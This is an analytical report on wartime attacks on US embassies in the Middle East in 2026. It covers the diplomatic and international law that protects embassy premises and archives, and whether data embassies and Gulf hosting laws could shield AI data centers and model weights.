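Many of the Iraqi militias that attacked US sites belong to the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella organization that is formally part of Iraq's security forces. ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts, judged that Iraq's caretaker government was struggling to assert its authority over the militias. From 7 March, the militias turned to more prominent targets, including the US embassy.

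Several attacks show how well the defenses worked:

- On 7 March a missile landed on the embassy's helipad, Iraqi security officials told reporters. Nobody reported casualties, according to Associated Press' *Baghdad US Embassy Strike Foiled by Air Defenses* (2026).
- On 10 March attackers launched six drones at the Baghdad Diplomatic Support Center, a large US site beside the airport. Defenders shot down five, and the sixth hit near a guard tower without injuring anyone, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US State Department Says US Diplomatic Facility Was Targeted in Iraq* (2026).
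- On 14 March a missile again struck the embassy's helipad, as Gambrell, Mednick and colleagues (2026), in *Iran stretches war into third week with missile strike on U.S. embassy*, reported. An Iraqi security source instead described a drone that hit satellite communications equipment.
- Early on 17 March attackers fired rockets and at least five drones at the embassy. Iraqi security sources called it the heaviest attack of the war so far. A witness saw three of the drones approach: the embassy's defenses shot down two and the third hit the compound, according to Nazeh and Rasheed (2026), in *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say*.
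- That evening another drone started a fire at the edge of the grounds, a security official said in AFP's *Security source says US embassy struck as explosions heard in Baghdad* (2026).

The embassy's main defense against these attacks was C-RAM, short for "counter rocket, artillery and mortar". Its radar tracks an incoming weapon and directs a rapid-fire gun that is meant to destroy it in the last seconds of flight. The system protects only a small area, and each gun can engage only one target at a time, so drones are more likely to get through when several arrive together.

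The C-RAM gun that defends the embassy is also a target. An Iraqi source in Shafaq News' *US Embassy attack damages satellite communications system in Baghdad* (2026) said that C-RAM failed to intercept a drone on 14 March, although the drone passed close by. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking organization, compared videos of an attack it dated to 13 March and found partial damage to the C-RAM system and a destroyed radar dome. The two reports may describe the same strike, since protective domes for radar and satellite antennas look alike. If the radar was hit, the embassy was more exposed to the next drone.

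Counting the 10 March attack and the witness's account of 17 March, the defenders stopped seven of nine drones, too small a sample to give a reliable success rate. ACLED's wider count is less favorable. Between 28 February and 16 March, Iraqi groups carried out more than 65 missile and drone attacks, and US and allied forces intercepted about 65 more. Even at the better rate, two of every nine drones would hit, and a data center's cooling equipment and transformers are harder to spread out or shelter than an embassy's staff. A company would also need the host country's permission to install a weapon like C-RAM, and probably a government to operate it.

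American officials counted many more attacks than ACLED did. In a mid-March State Department cable, they reported 292 militia attacks on US facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. tells all its embassies to ‘immediately’ review security after strikes* (2026). In May an official reported more than 600 in Iraq during the war, or about 15 a day until the ceasefire (The National's *US sites in Iraq hit more than 600 times* (2026)). The officials may have counted each drone separately where ACLED counted whole attacks. The May total exceeds the Congressional Research Service's worldwide count for 1970 to 2012. The two figures measure different things, but a peacetime average is a poor guide to the danger in a war.

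### Washington's complaint and Iraq's answer

On 8 April, the day after the ceasefire began, the militias announced a two-week halt to their attacks, according to The New Arab's *US summons Iraq envoy over attacks by Iran-backed groups*. Drones still struck around the Diplomatic Support Center that day, according to Rudaw's own tracking in *US condemns ‘ambush’ on diplomats in Baghdad* (2026). The US government also reported an ambush of its diplomats in Baghdad but gave no details.

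Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau summoned the Iraqi ambassador the next day. According to the U.S. State Department's *Deputy Secretary Landau’s Meeting with Iraqi Ambassador Khirullah* (2026), Landau acknowledged that Iraqi forces had tried to respond but complained of the government's "failure to prevent these attacks". He also said that people associated with the government were giving the militias "political, financial, and operational cover".

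Iraq is not known to have publicly answered that second charge. In March it maintained that the attackers were acting against the state. Prime Minister Mohammed Shia al-Sudani called the 7 March attack a "terrorist act" by "rogue groups" and ordered the security agencies to pursue them. After the strike on the Diplomatic Support Center, the defense ministry promised to confront everyone involved but did not mention the damage to the American site.

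Both governments could have been telling the truth, because Iraqi soldiers closed off the district around the embassy in mid-March while other men on the state's payroll were probably firing at it. The American official who gave the total in May described "a very blurry line" between the state and the militias. He wanted Iraq to expel the militias from state institutions and stop paying their fighters. In June, two militias announced they would begin handing over their heavy weapons.

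Landau's wording matters legally because failing to prevent an attack is a less serious charge than carrying one out. A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. If an official unit of the Popular Mobilization Forces fired on the embassy, Washington could argue that Iraq's own agents attacked it, but would first have to prove which unit fired. The International Court of Justice made a similar finding against Congo in the Kinshasa case. A company negotiating protection for a data center in such a country should ask which armed groups the government pays and which of them obey it.

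### Riyadh and Kuwait: hosts under attack

Two drones hit the US embassy in Riyadh on 3 March. The Saudi defense ministry reported a "limited fire" and some damage (Azhari, 2026, *US embassy in Riyadh hit by drones, Saudi defence ministry says*). But according to an American alert seen by The Washington Post, part of the roof collapsed and there was smoke throughout the main building.

American officials described an even more serious attack in April, in a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Jerusalem Post. The first drone got past the air defenses around the city's diplomatic quarter and broke a hole in the embassy. A minute later, a second drone flew through the hole and exploded. The drones reached a secure area where several hundred people work during the day, and hit the CIA station. The fire burned for half a day and damaged three floors beyond repair. The officials said that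 an attack during working hours could have caused mass casualties. Another drone may have been aimed at the home of the top American diplomat, a few hundred feet away.

Saudi Arabia had a strong reason of its own to stop the drones, because Iran was also attacking Saudi territory. It said it had shot down eight other drones near Riyadh and another city. Its duty was to try to protect the embassy, not to guarantee its safety, so it probably kept its promise to the United States even though the drones wrecked the embassy.

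The gap between the first Saudi statement and the later American accounts shows that official damage reports can be unreliable. A host government under attack may not want the attacker to know how well a strike worked. The United States had similar reasons for silence, and a former CIA counterterrorism chief complained of a "complete blackout" on damage to US embassies and bases. The owner of a damaged data center would find it harder to hide the damage, because customers would notice that their services had stopped. Amazon's sites in the region came under attack in the same days.

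Iran also attacked the US embassy in Kuwait. Kuwait's foreign ministry condemned the strike on 3 March but did not describe the damage. The embassy suspended operations that month and resumed them on 24 June, according to Arab Times' *US Embassy in Kuwait resumes operations after wartime closure* (2026). At first it offered only emergency services to Americans.

The embassy in Riyadh also closed on 3 March. It is unclear when it fully reopened, but it had non-essential staff again by October, when the State Department ordered them to leave.

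### What law covers a third state's attack

Kuwait accused Iran of breaking the Geneva Conventions and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations by attacking the US embassy in Kuwait. Its foreign ministry argued that these treaties guarantee the inviolability of embassies even in armed conflict (Arab Times' *Kuwait Condemns ‘Flagrant’ Iranian Attack on US Embassy in Kuwait* (2026)).

The legal writer Anvesh Jain had rejected that reading of the Vienna Convention two years earlier in *Reassuring the Inviolability of Diplomatic Premises*, arguing that the Convention governs only relations between the sending state and the host. On this view, Kuwait owed the United States protection for the embassy, but Iran, as a third state, owed it nothing under the Convention.

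The text partly supports Kuwait. Article 22 first declares the premises inviolable without saying who must respect that, and mentions the host's agents only in the next sentence. But the rest of the article deals with the host, and the Convention's article on third states is about transit, so Jain's reading fits the treaty better. That reading does not make an attack on an embassy lawful, because three other bodies of law still apply.

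The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself. A drone strike on an embassy in Kuwait is also an attack on Kuwait's territory.

The laws of war normally treat embassies as civilian objects. An attacker may target a civilian building only if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

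The third is a 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats and other internationally protected persons. It makes a violent attack on official premises a crime if the attack is likely to endanger such a person. Its parties must prosecute suspects or extradite them, so it is aimed at individual attackers and does little if the attacker's own government gave the order. Because it protects people, it also may not cover a strike on an empty building.

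Lawyers disputed how these rules apply after an Israeli air strike on 1 April 2024 destroyed a consular building at Iran's embassy in Damascus. The strike killed seven members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, including two generals. Israel did not formally claim responsibility, but an Israeli military spokesperson called the target "a military building of Quds Forces disguised as a civilian building", referring to the Guards' foreign operations branch.

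If the officers were planning attacks there, Israel could argue that the building had lost its civilian protection and that the strike was self-defense. It could also argue that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop them, a justification the United States had endorsed in its 2014 air campaign against the Islamic State group.

The case against the strike is that Syria had not consented to it and that Iran's ambassador lived on the top two floors. Jain thought Israel might be able to justify the strike, but only with evidence that these officers were involved in planning an attack and that an air strike at that moment was the only way to disrupt it. Even then, Jain considered the strike unwise because it put Israel's embassies in more danger. Iran promptly declared that those embassies were no longer safe.

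Iran, the attacker in 2026, could use Israel's argument for its 2024 strike and point to the CIA station in Riyadh. That defense would be weak without evidence that the station was helping to direct the war, because intelligence work alone does not make a whole embassy a military target. But the 2024 strike made the argument easier to use, and each use weakens embassies' protection in practice.

A state can pay compensation without a court case. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States apologized, paid millions of dollars and disciplined those responsible. But the United States was trying to repair relations with China, and Iran had no such motive in March 2026.

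A privately owned data center has less legal protection against a third state than an embassy. Its technicians are not internationally protected persons, so its owners would have to rely mainly on the UN Charter and the laws of war. If the site also ran models for the US military, an attacker could more plausibly argue that it was a lawful target.

### Withdrawal, return and new warnings

When the bombing began, the US embassy in Beirut was the only American post under orders to send non-emergency staff home. Staff at posts in Israel had received permission to leave voluntarily a day earlier. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), eight senators complained that Washington ordered most other withdrawals only after much of the region's airspace had closed. President Trump explained the lack of an evacuation plan by saying that "it happened all very quickly".

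The senators, all Democrats, replied that the United States had spent weeks preparing for a possible attack and had built up its forces in public. They had a point, but evacuating a dozen embassies would also have alerted Iran that the attack was close. A government planning a surprise attack has the same reason not to warn the owners of nearby data centers, including AI companies.

Within weeks the State Department ordered non-emergency staff and families out of Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May the Baghdad embassy still had only a skeleton crew. Hansler reported in *US embassies in the Middle East prepare for extended period* that many of the families had left nearly all their belongings behind and could not sign long leases at home because they might have to return at short notice.

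Department rules limit an ordered departure to 180 days. As that limit approached in August, the war was not safely over. An agreement had collapsed, and the two sides had exchanged strikes for more than a week in late July. The department therefore moved posts to "restricted operations", a status that caps the number of staff but can last as long as necessary.

Some families then began to return. US posts in Israel took back all family members in the last week of August, and the embassy in Qatar also reopened to families. The embassy in Lebanon admitted only relatives over 21, and those in Bahrain and Kuwait admitted only relatives over 18. According to Lee (2026), in *US diplomats and family members slowly begin to return*, the returns resulted mainly from personnel rules, under which displaced diplomats were about to lose housing and other benefits. The returns are therefore poor evidence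 that the region had become safer.

The State Department reversed course in October. On October 21 it ordered non-essential staff and families to leave Saudi Arabia, and on October 23 it cut staff in the United Arab Emirates, Lebanon, Qatar and Jordan. Also on October 23, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a memo that Iranian plots to kill Americans had reached "advanced stages" in the Middle East and some other countries. Ravid (2026) published the memo in *U.S. intel memo warns of "advanced" Iranian plots to kill officials abroad*. In it, Clayton offered to lower the classification of as much of the intelligence as possible so that Rubio could share it with more of the people at risk. Officials also feared that the Houthis in Yemen would extend their attacks beyond Saudi Arabia.

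The administration confirmed that the memo was genuine. US agencies considered the threat to Americans in the region the highest since the war began, according to *Iran in ‘advanced stages’ of planning attacks against Americans, officials say* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times. One official cautioned that Iran's ability to strike outside the region was limited and fell short of its ambitions. In early November, the US again warned its Middle East embassies, including the one in Jerusalem, about Iranian plots and the Houthis (Edelson and Ben Ari, *US warns Jerusalem embassy of Iranian plots to target American officials*, 2026).

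## The Paris mansion case: whether a data center could count as embassy premises

If the United States could declare an American data center abroad part of an embassy, the host country's police could not enter it and its courts could not seize it. Equatorial Guinea tried this with a mansion in Paris, days after French investigators began seizing cars there. France refused to accept the building as an embassy, and in 2020 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had never become one. No court is known to have decided the question for a data center, but the ruling and the treaty's text answer much of it.

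### The mansion on avenue Foch

In December 2008 the French branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, accused several African heads of state and their relatives of investing stolen public money in France. French judges opened an inquiry in 2010. They looked at how Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, who was Equatorial Guinea's agriculture minister at the time and the son of its president, had acquired a building at 42 avenue Foch.

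According to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 11 December 2020* (2020), investigators seized Obiang's luxury cars at the mansion on 28 September 2011 and took more from nearby parking lots on 3 October. Equatorial Guinea protested on the first day but did not mention an embassy. On 4 October it told France that the building had been at its disposal for years and that it used the building for its diplomatic mission. Paper signs reading "Embassy premises" went up the same day. France replied a week later that the building was private and subject to ordinary law.

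Equatorial Guinea then called the mansion the official residence of its delegate to UNESCO, who was also running the embassy. Investigators searched it again in February 2012 and removed more property, none of which belonged to the mission. In July a judge found that Obiang was the real owner and had paid for the building at least partly with the proceeds of the alleged crimes. The judge ordered its attachment, which preserves a building so that a court can confiscate it later. Eight days after the order, Equatorial Guinea announced that its embassy had moved in. France still recognized only the old address, on the boulevard de Courcelles.

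A French court convicted Obiang, by then vice-president, of money laundering in 2017 and ordered the mansion confiscated. France could not carry out the order because the International Court of Justice had told it in December 2016 to treat the building like an embassy until the case before that court ended. The claim to embassy status eventually failed, but it protected the mansion for four years.

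### The court's test

Article 1 of the Vienna Convention defines the premises of the mission as buildings, or parts of buildings, "used for the purposes of the mission", whoever owns them. The court found this of little help, because the definition does not explain how a building gains that status or whether the host has any say. It drew its answer from other parts of the treaty and from what states do:

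- Under Article 2, states establish permanent missions by mutual consent, which is hard to reconcile with one state imposing an address on the other.
- A host can expel an unwelcome diplomat but has no similar power over an unwelcome building. If it could not object, it would have to protect the building against its will or break off relations. Article 45 would oblige it to protect the building even then.
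- According to the treaty's preamble, diplomatic immunities exist so that missions can work, not to benefit individuals. A free choice of buildings would invite that kind of abuse.
- Germany, South Africa, Brazil and other states require approval in advance, and the court knew of no argument that this breaks the treaty.

The court concluded that a host's objection prevents a building from becoming embassy premises if the objection is timely and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. The host needs no law or published procedure to object, and it does not have to consult the sending state first. Article 21 still requires it to help the sending state find somewhere suitable.

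France met all three conditions. It objected within a week and again each time the claim came up. The criminal inquiry gave it a reasonable ground to object, since accepting the mansion as an embassy might have blocked further searches. Equatorial Guinea could not show that France had treated another country better in a comparable case, and it still had its old embassy in Paris.

Equatorial Guinea also argued that France had recognized the building by its conduct. French officials had obtained visas there, and the authorities had protected it during a demonstration in 2015 and an election in 2016. The International Court of Justice held that neither amounted to recognition. By the same reasoning, a host does not accept an American data center as embassy premises by posting police outside it.

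### Why seven judges disagreed

The judges voted nine to seven that the mansion had never been embassy premises. *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020), the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, outlines most of the minority's opinions. The minority mainly argued that the treaty's definition depends on use and does not mention the host's approval.

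*Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* identifies seven provisions of the Convention that require the host's consent and two that let it object. The definition of premises is not among them. In Robinson's view, a host that fears abuse can expel enough diplomats to disable the mission.

Four other judges, including the court's president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, also thought the mansion had become embassy premises, and three of them dated the change to the move in July 2012. But Yusuf and two of the other three voted that France had not broken the treaty. Yusuf reasoned that the searches came before the move and that a confiscation would change the building's owner but not its status.

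The minority's reading fits the words of Article 1 better, but the majority has the stronger practical argument. If use were the only test, a government could protect a minister's house by moving some desks into it. The disagreement matters less for AI than the close vote suggests, because a data center that serves paying customers is not used for the purposes of a mission and so would fail the minority's test too.

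### Applying the treaty to an AI site

Even if the United States asked for embassy status for an AI data center and the host had not yet objected, the site would have to satisfy four articles of the Convention.

Article 1 makes ownership irrelevant, so the United States could rent the land or the building. It is less clear when "use" begins. Equatorial Guinea argued that it is enough to assign a building to the mission and start refurbishing it, while France argued that the mission must actually be using it. The court did not need to decide which was right. If France is right, a data center would have no embassy protection during construction, which is when the Soviets planted microphones in the new US embassy in Moscow.

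**Article 3** lists a mission's functions:

- representing the sending state;
- protecting its interests and those of its nationals;
- negotiating with the host;
- reporting on the country by lawful means;
- promoting friendly relations, including economic, cultural and scientific ones.

The convention's list of embassy functions is not exhaustive. American lawyers could argue that a data center develops economic and scientific relations, or that guarding a company's model weights protects the interests of a national. Both arguments go too far, since they would also make an American car factory or bank vault count as embassy premises. The International Law Commission added economic relations to the list in its final draft, but it left trade missions out of the treaty because states usually cover them in separate agreements. A model that translates cables for diplomats serves a listed function,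 but one that writes software for local businesses does not.

Article 12, the rule at issue in Benghazi, requires the host's express prior consent for offices outside the embassy's city. A host's silence may in effect amount to accepting a building in the capital, but not elsewhere. The International Court of Justice found this rule unsurprising, because the host would probably need to make special security arrangements. Few capitals have spare land and power for a large AI site, so most such sites would need express consent.

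Article 41 forbids any use of the premises incompatible with the mission's functions. Renting out computing power from an embassy compound would probably break this rule. But the article also recognizes functions set by "special agreements" between the two states, so a host state could agree to other uses.

A host has good reason to be careful about what it allows, because under the Tehran ruling it could not enter the site to stop misuse. It would also lose revenue, since the Convention exempts a mission's premises from property taxes and its official equipment from customs duties. The mission would still have to pay for services such as electricity. Other countries might ask for the same treatment, because Article 47 forbids a host to discriminate between states. The host could answer that the article also lets two states agree to treat each other better than the Convention requires.

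### Model weights as archives

Article 24 protects a mission's archives wherever they are, so it might protect model weights stored outside an embassy. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) is a useful guide to what counts as an archive, although it binds only British courts.

The format of the weights should not be a problem. Lord Mance, who gave the main judgment, quoted Eileen Denza's view that Article 24 covers "all physical items storing information". He readily accepted that archives include computer disks and that copies of archived documents are also inviolable. It is harder to show that the weights belong to a mission, as the facts of the case illustrate.

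Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1971 and 1973. In 2010 it created a marine reserve around the islands and ended commercial fishing there. Bancoult, the head of a Chagossian refugee group, argued that the real purpose was to make it impracticable for the islanders to return. His main evidence was a May 2009 cable from the US embassy in London that appeared to record a conversation with British officials about the plan. WikiLeaks passed the cable to newspapers, which published it. A lower court would not let Bancoult rely on it as genuine, because the embassy's archives were inviolable.

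The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the lower court should have admitted the cable, for two reasons:

- **It was no longer in the embassy's archive.** The embassy had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and the leak probably came from one of the recipients. Their copies belonged to the US government at large. Lord Sumption's test was whether the mission's own staff controlled the document, as opposed to other agents of the same government.
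- **It was already public.** Newspapers had destroyed its confidentiality, and Bancoult was not responsible for that.

Bancoult still lost, because five of the seven judges thought the cable would not have changed the result.

Archive status generally prevents the host's courts from using a document stolen from a mission's archive, as long as the document has not become public. Lord Sumption reasoned that a court is part of the host state, so using the document would itself violate the archive. There may be an exception for state security. In 1946, a Canadian court allowed prosecutors to use papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy, but the UK Supreme Court noted that this decision is controversial.

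An AI company's weights would fail the control test because they are the company's records. Weights held by another US agency would also fail, because its staff do not belong to the mission. If an embassy ran its own copy of a model on machines its staff controlled, it could make a good case that the copy was part of its archive. But the host could still use ordinary law to demand the identical file from the company's data center across town, without touching the embassy's copy.

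Diplomats' questions to a model and its answers have a stronger claim to protection than the weights do, as does a version of the model trained on the embassy's files. These are records of the mission's work, and they might remain protected on a company's server. But the judges did not decide whether a mission keeps control of records held by a private company. Lady Hale would take account of the mission's restrictions on further use of a document, so a contract that barred the company from reading or sharing the records should help.

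If a thief posted an embassy's model online, the protection would probably end, and the embassy would have little left to claim. If the thief kept the model secret and a copy reached the host government, the host would, in Denza's view, have to return it immediately and could not use it. The embassy could demand the copy back only if it found out that the host had it.

### An embassy's server and a company's cluster

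Courts have not tested the answers in this table, which are inferences from the two rulings and the Convention.

| AI asset in the host country | Embassy premises? | Mission archives? |
|---|---|---|
| US government server inside an existing embassy, for embassy work | Yes | Yes for embassy records, probably for weights its staff control |
| Separate server room in the capital, for embassy work only | Yes, unless the host validly objects | As above |
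| Separate server room in another city, for embassy work only | Only with the host's express consent in advance | As above |
| Company cluster on leased land, serving customers | No | No |
| Company cluster that also does some embassy work | At most a separate part that only the embassy uses | Embassy records only, if the embassy keeps control |

A server inside an existing embassy has the strongest claim to protection, because the host has already accepted the building as embassy premises. The United States would not need permission to install the server unless it used a wireless transmitter. Article 22 also protects property on the premises from search and seizure regardless of who owns it, so it could protect a company's machine that the embassy used for its own work. But an embassy is an office building without the power supply for a cluster that trains frontier models, so embassy status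 cannot protect the most expensive AI assets.

A separate room in a commercial data center would be an awkward compromise. The host's police could not enter the embassy's room, but they could enter the rest of the building, which might contain the power and cooling equipment. The company could not rely on the room to protect its other machines.

The United States would also have to claim embassy status early. If an ambassador declared a data center an embassy after the host had begun investigating it, the United States would repeat Equatorial Guinea's mistake. The investigation would give the host a reasonable ground to object, and a prompt letter of objection would be enough.

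The host's consent matters even more for a company's cluster, because the site does not do the work of a diplomatic mission and only a special agreement could protect it. A host willing to give up its power to search such a site does not need to call it an embassy. It can promise inviolability for the servers directly, as Luxembourg has done by treaty for other governments' data.

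## Data embassies: Luxembourg's treaties and the Gulf's laws

Since 2018 Estonia has kept government data on its own servers in Luxembourg, in rooms that Luxembourg's police may not normally enter without Estonia's approval. Such a site, which diplomats call a data embassy, is the nearest thing to an embassy for computers. Luxembourg consented to it, whereas France never agreed to treat Equatorial Guinea's mansion in Paris as an embassy. Bahrain has since passed a law that also covers private companies' data, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a more ambitious one.

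### Why Estonia wanted servers abroad

Estonia runs much of its government online. In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks. Estonia lost no information, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, but the attacks strengthened the case for a second location from which the state could keep running.

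The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it that November by 58 votes to 2. The bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), contains the agreement's full text and the government's explanation. Luxembourg already hosted data centers for international organizations, but this was the first it would host for a foreign state.

Luxembourg had a commercial motive. According to committee minutes in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), the parliament's file on the bill, the main economic benefit would be to the country's reputation as a place for governments and international bodies to keep data. Luxembourg therefore has a reason to keep its promise apart from any concern for its own embassy in Estonia, because it could lose other clients if it searched one client's servers.

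### The agreement beside the Vienna Convention

The preamble places the agreement "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention but calls the Convention insufficient for hosting data. The government's memorandum to parliament said that the site is not an embassy in law or diplomacy and that the Convention does not apply to it. Estonia's protection therefore comes from the agreement's ten articles, many of which borrow the Convention's wording.

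| Subject | Vienna Convention | 2017 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by host officials | Only with the head of mission's consent | Only with Estonia's approval, which Luxembourg may presume in a fire or similar emergency |
| Search and seizure | Forbidden | Forbidden, and the equipment is immune from "every form of legal process" |
| Protection against other people | "All appropriate steps" | "All appropriate measures", judged by how Luxembourg protects itself |
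| Peace and dignity of the site | Host must protect them | Not mentioned |
| Archives | Inviolable wherever they are | Inviolable if Estonia stores them on the premises |
| Communications | Free, in code and by courier | The same, with an explicit right to encrypt |
| Staff | Diplomats have immunity | No immunity |
| Disputes | Left to a separate optional protocol | Binding arbitration |
| End of the arrangement | Host must still protect the premises and archives | 24 months' notice, then return of the data and equipment |

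Under Articles 1 and 2, Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in full working order, for which Estonia pays rent. Estonia owns the equipment and decides what data and systems to store on it.

Article 3 adopts the Convention's ban on search, requisition, attachment and execution, but adds an emergency exception like the one for consulates. The exception makes sense for a server room, because a fire could destroy the machines before the host reached anyone in Tallinn. A hostile host could also use an emergency as a pretext to enter. The agreement limits this risk by allowing entry only when a danger to safety calls for immediate protective measures.

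Article 4 is the counterpart of the special duty in Article 22(2), but it also specifies that Luxembourg's measures are appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg itself receives. According to the government's memorandum, the building will also meet NATO's standards for physical security.

This test is easier to apply than the Convention's, but it may require less protection, because it does not become stricter as the threat to the site grows. Estonia has more to fear from Russian sabotage than Luxembourg does, but Luxembourg could argue that it had done enough by guarding Estonia's servers as well as it guards its own.

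Under Article 6, everything Estonia stores on the premises counts as an archive of the Estonian state. Files from any Estonian ministry qualify, which avoids the problem in the Chagos case, where the UK Supreme Court asked whether an embassy's own staff controlled a document. But the protection attaches to data stored on the premises, and Article 6 lacks the Convention's phrase "wherever they may be", so a copy carried out of the building might no longer be covered.

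The same article treats the site's official communications like those of a diplomatic mission. Nobody may censor them, and the protection extends to data storage devices (the agreement's examples include magnetic tapes and diskettes). Estonia may also send and receive official communications by diplomatic courier, which gives it a protected way to move a disk. If a disaster cuts communications, the site has the same priority as embassies for restoring them.

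Article 7, which resembles the Convention's Article 41, forbids Estonia to use the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose. This would make it hard for Estonia to rent spare capacity to a company.

The agreement gives no immunity to people. An Estonian technician who visits the servers can be arrested like any other visitor, unless the technician is also an accredited diplomat. A host that wanted a password could leave the machines alone and pressure the person who knew it.

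### Who guards the servers

Luxembourg is responsible for guarding Estonia's servers. The agreement names Luxembourg's state IT center, the CTIE, as the authority in charge on its side. The agreement guarantees access for Estonia's representative but does not mention Estonian guards. The servers are in a LuxConnect data center certified at Tier IV, a grade for buildings that keep running when a component fails.

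Estonia therefore lacks most of the layers of protection that surround a US embassy, and relies on a friendly host and on how it sets up its machines. The parliamentary committee heard that an online attack was fairly unlikely because the center would have no link to the internet. Estonia can also encrypt the data it stores there and keep the keys at home, so that a guard who stole a disk couldn't read it.

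### How the agreement ends

Either country can end the agreement by giving 24 months' notice. After the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify that representative, Luxembourg must protect Estonia's archives and equipment as well as it protects its own archives, and give them only to a legal representative of Estonia.

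That last clause would matter most if a foreign power occupied Estonia and installed its own government. The text does not mention this danger, but the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, and a copy of the state's records abroad would be most valuable if that happened again. The clause has no time limit and is more specific than the Convention's Article 45, which does not deal with rival claimants.

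If the two countries cannot settle a dispute about the agreement themselves, three arbitrators decide it. Each side has two months to appoint one, and those two choose the third. If the appointments are still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them. The arbitrators' decision is binding, but the agreement sets out no procedure for emergency orders, so a host could finish copying the data long before the tribunal met.

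Monaco followed with its own agreement on 15 July 2021. It keeps a duplicate of its government cloud at Bissen in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg government cites a recommended distance of 120 kilometers between two storage sites, which Monaco cannot meet at home because its territory covers about two square kilometers.

### Bahrain: protection by the host's own law

Bahrain changed its own law to attract cloud companies and their foreign customers, so no foreign government has to sign anything. The law is *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), cited here in the Ministry of Legal Affairs' English version, which includes amendments up to July 2024.

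The decree covers "customer content", meaning whatever a foreign customer transfers to a cloud provider's data center in Bahrain. The customer's home courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over this content, and their law applies to it. This holds only if Bahrain's Council of Ministers has designated both the data center and the customer's home state, neither of which the decree itself names.

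Suppose Bahrain had designated the United States, and an American court ordered a provider in Bahrain to disclose an American company's files. The provider would have to inform Bahrain's Attorney General in writing and supply a copy of the order. If the order was final and the American court asked for help, the Bahraini authorities would have to enforce it.

Unlike Estonia's agreement, the decree covers private customers. Its definition of content includes software, data and the results of computation, which is probably broad enough to cover model weights and a model's answers. But the decree protects only what a customer hands to a provider. An AI company that rented servers from a cloud company in Bahrain could claim protection for its weights. A cloud company that ran its own model on its own servers might not be able to, because no customer would have handed it the weights. This is an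 inference from the decree's wording. The cloud company might get around the problem by making a separate subsidiary the customer.

The decree also does not make the premises inviolable, require Bahrain to guard them, or protect the servers as property. A company would have to rely on ordinary Bahraini law or a treaty for these protections. Section 5 preserves any extra protection that other laws and agreements provide.

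Bahrain can withdraw the protection more quickly than Luxembourg can. The Council of Ministers may remove a country or a data center from the list, and the decree then continues to apply to it for 120 days. If Bahrain repealed the whole decree, the repealing law would determine whether those 120 days still applied.

### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines the two approaches. The country's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, opened it for public comment on 14 April 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that the term "AI" appears in the draft's title but not in its body, which refers to "advanced technologies" instead. A hub can be a whole data center or a clearly separated part of one, and the draft describes three kinds.

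A private hub holds a foreign government's data under that government's law and for its sole use. The two states must first sign an agreement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the foreign government would receive "appropriate immunities and privileges" for staff, premises, communications, data and technology. Covering staff goes further than Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia.

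An extended hub also needs a bilateral agreement, but a private operator runs it and can serve other customers. The foreign government must guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with good practice in data protection and cybersecurity. CMS found the draft unclear on whether an extended hub would have the same immunities as a private hub. This is the draft's most important gap for an American company, because only an extended hub combines a private operator with an agreement between governments.

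A virtual hub is closest to Bahrain's model. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs it with the authorities' approval, and the law of the customer's home country governs the customer's content. The home country does not need a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, but Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that Saudi Arabia must first approve it as a "designated foreign state".

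The regulator's announcement (CST, 2025) described the extended and virtual models as aimed at "major AI and Cloud Computing companies". EnterpriseAM, a business news service, summarized a Bloomberg report suggesting that the United States could use data embassies to control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep China from obtaining advanced military AI through Saudi companies. A hub agreement could place such a site under American law, but somebody would still have to check who was using the chips. The terms of US chip export licenses deal with that check more directly.

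Saudi Arabia would keep several ways out:

- For virtual hubs, it could "take action" if it reasonably considered that the hosting might harm the kingdom "or any other state". A neighbor at war with the United States could complain that a model in the hub was helping American forces.
- For any hub, the Council of Ministers could end the arrangement to protect the country's safety, national security or sovereignty.
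- It could also end an agreement if it no longer had diplomatic relations with the other country.

The last of these reverses Article 45, under which an embassy keeps its protection after a break in relations. For a hub, such a break would be a reason to withdraw protection.

Lawyers disagree about how much time a customer would have to leave after a hub is terminated. Pinsent Masons reports that the law would continue to apply to any terminated hub for at least 120 days, so that data and services could move to another provider. Another law firm, Al Tamimi & Company (2025), reads the 120 days as applying to virtual hubs, while the bilateral agreement sets the period for the other two kinds. A government negotiating such an agreement would be wise to write the period into it.

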